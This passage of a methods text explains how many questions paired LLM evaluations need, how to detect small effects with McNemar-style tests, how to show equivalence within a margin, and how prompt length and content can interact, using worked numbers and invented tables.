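The required number depends on the size of the effect and on how many answers change. Let d be the share of questions whose outcome differs between two conditions, and δ the difference in accuracy that the researcher wants to detect. For a test at the 5% level with 80% power (an 80% chance of a significant result if the effect is real), the number of questions is

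n = (1.96√d + 0.84√(d − δ²))² / δ²

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% level and the 80% power. Suppose that 15% of outcomes change and the researcher wants to detect 3 points. Then

n = (1.96√0.15 + 0.84√(0.15 − 0.03²))² / 0.03² ≈ 1,300

In a sample of this size, about 195 outcomes would change, perhaps 117 for the better and 78 for the worse. A closely related formula in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) gives nearly the same answer. The table shows how the number grows.

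| Share of outcomes that change | To detect 5 points | To detect 3 points | To detect 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 150 | 430 | 3,900 |
| 10% | 310 | 870 | 7,800 |
| 15% | 470 | 1,300 | 11,800 |
| 20% | 620 | 1,740 | 15,700 |

A pilot run is the best way to estimate the share of input pairs whose outcome will change. In *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), a search for biases that models don't mention, the outcome changed for between 5% and 20% of pairs, so 15% is a reasonable guess but may be wrong.

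If the number of questions is already fixed, the formula can instead be used to find the smallest detectable effect. The derivation in *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) implies that this is roughly 2.8√(d/n). In Huang's comparison of skill files with the office-supply guide, 49 of 504 outcomes changed, so the smallest effect it could reliably detect was about 4 points. The true figure may be somewhat higher because the nine configurations shared the same 56 tasks.

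Effects are harder to detect in small subgroups. According to *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing fairness, it takes about 30 changed outcomes to detect even a three-to-one split between changes in one direction and changes in the other. If 15% of outcomes change, reaching 30 takes 200 questions, and the split amounts to a net effect of 7.5 percentage points. *Qistas* reports any group of fewer than 25 pairs as an insufficient sample.

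Standard sample-size calculators can also give the wrong number of questions. Many are designed for conditions tested on separate sets of questions, and users may then try to correct the result for pairing. Kotawala shows that for accuracies of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.3 between the paired results, this correction gives 515 questions with three common tools or formulas, but the right number is 1,028.

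The choice of test also matters a little. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* finds that the exact version and the version with a continuity correction have considerably less power than the plain one. It recommends either the plain version or the "mid-p" version, which adjusts the exact test to make it less conservative. The formula above assumes the plain version. In one of Kotawala's comparisons, two models scored 0.46 points apart on 10,042 questions, and the plain test gave a p-value of 0.049 while the exact test gave 0.054. Reliably detecting a gap of that size would take about twice as many questions, whichever side of 0.05 the p-value falls on.

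### Showing that an effect is negligible

A non-significant test can't support the common claim that length makes no difference. With 100 questions and 15% of outcomes changing, for instance, an experiment would usually miss a true 3-point effect.

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The researcher first states a margin, the largest difference that would be too small to matter. The test then asks whether the data rule out a difference beyond that margin in either direction. In practice, the two conditions count as equivalent at the 5% level if the whole 90% interval for their difference lies inside the margin. (It is a 90% interval because the method consists of two one-sided tests, each at 5%.)

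In the invented example with Ana's question, the model answered 30 of the 500 questions correctly with the hint but not with the first filler, and 25 correctly with the filler but not with the hint. The difference is 1 point, and its 90% interval runs from about −1.4 to +3.4. With a margin of 4 points, the hint and the filler are equivalent. With a margin of 2, the result is inconclusive, since the experiment has shown neither a difference nor equivalence. The researcher must choose the margin before seeing the data, because otherwise it's easy to pick one that gives the desired answer.

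The same reasoning applies to the length effect in Li and colleagues' test with earlier replies. Its 95% interval, from −3.9 to +3.5 points, supports equivalence within 4 points but not within 2.

Showing equivalence usually takes more data than people expect. If the true difference is zero and 15% of outcomes change, reaching 80% power requires about 1,400 questions for an equivalence margin of 3 points and about 3,200 for a margin of 2 points.

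### When length and content interact

There may be no single length effect, even in a large experiment with a good filler. Suppose a researcher tests the hint both in the short prompt and in one with 2,000 extra tokens of neutral prose. The versions without the hint have filler of equal length in its place. The scores are invented.

| | Short prompt | 2,000 extra tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Without the hint | 60% | 50% |
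| With the hint | 66% | 64% |

The hint is worth 6 points in the short prompt and 14 in the long one. The extra tokens cost 10 points without the hint and 2 with it. Going from the top left cell to the bottom right raises the score by 4 points in total, and there are two ways to divide this gain:

- add the tokens first and then the hint: −10 for length, +14 for content
- add the hint first and then the tokens: +6 for content, −2 for length

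Both calculations are correct. A researcher could average them and report −6 and +10, but averaging is a convention, and the averages would describe neither prompt. The interaction is the difference between the hint's two effects, 14 − 6 = 8 points, and it belongs to length and content jointly. Reporting all four scores is more informative than reporting the averages.

An ordinary experiment with a bare prompt, a filler and a text can't reveal an interaction like this, because it covers only three of the four combinations of length and content. The fourth would have the text's content without its length, which is impossible, although a much shorter paraphrase comes close. The usual split therefore adds length first and content second.

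Liu's results have the same pattern. With neutral filler, the median loss for Qwen2.5-1.5B was close to zero at both 8,000 and 32,000 tokens. With competing text, it was 2.82 at the shorter length and 4.76 at the longer one, so the probability of the right code fell by a further factor of seven. The harm from the extra 24,000 tokens therefore depended on what they contained. But the number of contradictions also grew with length, so these results don't isolate an interaction between length and content. A cleaner test would keep the number of contradictions the same at both lengths.

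A score near its limit can also create an apparent interaction. If the model gets 98% of questions right with the short prompt, the hint can add at most 2 points there. Choosing questions that the model gets right about half the time in every condition reduces this problem.

To test for an interaction, the researcher can calculate the hint's effect on each question at both lengths, subtract one from the other, and check whether the average difference differs from zero. *Investigating the Influence of Prompt and Response Languages* uses a regression with an interaction term for a similar purpose, and gives each question its own baseline because 1,348 responses to the same 68 questions aren't independent. Interactions are harder to detect than simple effects because the noise from two comparisons adds up. If 15% of outcomes change in each comparison and the changes are unrelated, detecting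 a 3-point interaction takes about 2,600 questions, twice as many as detecting a 3-point effect at one length.
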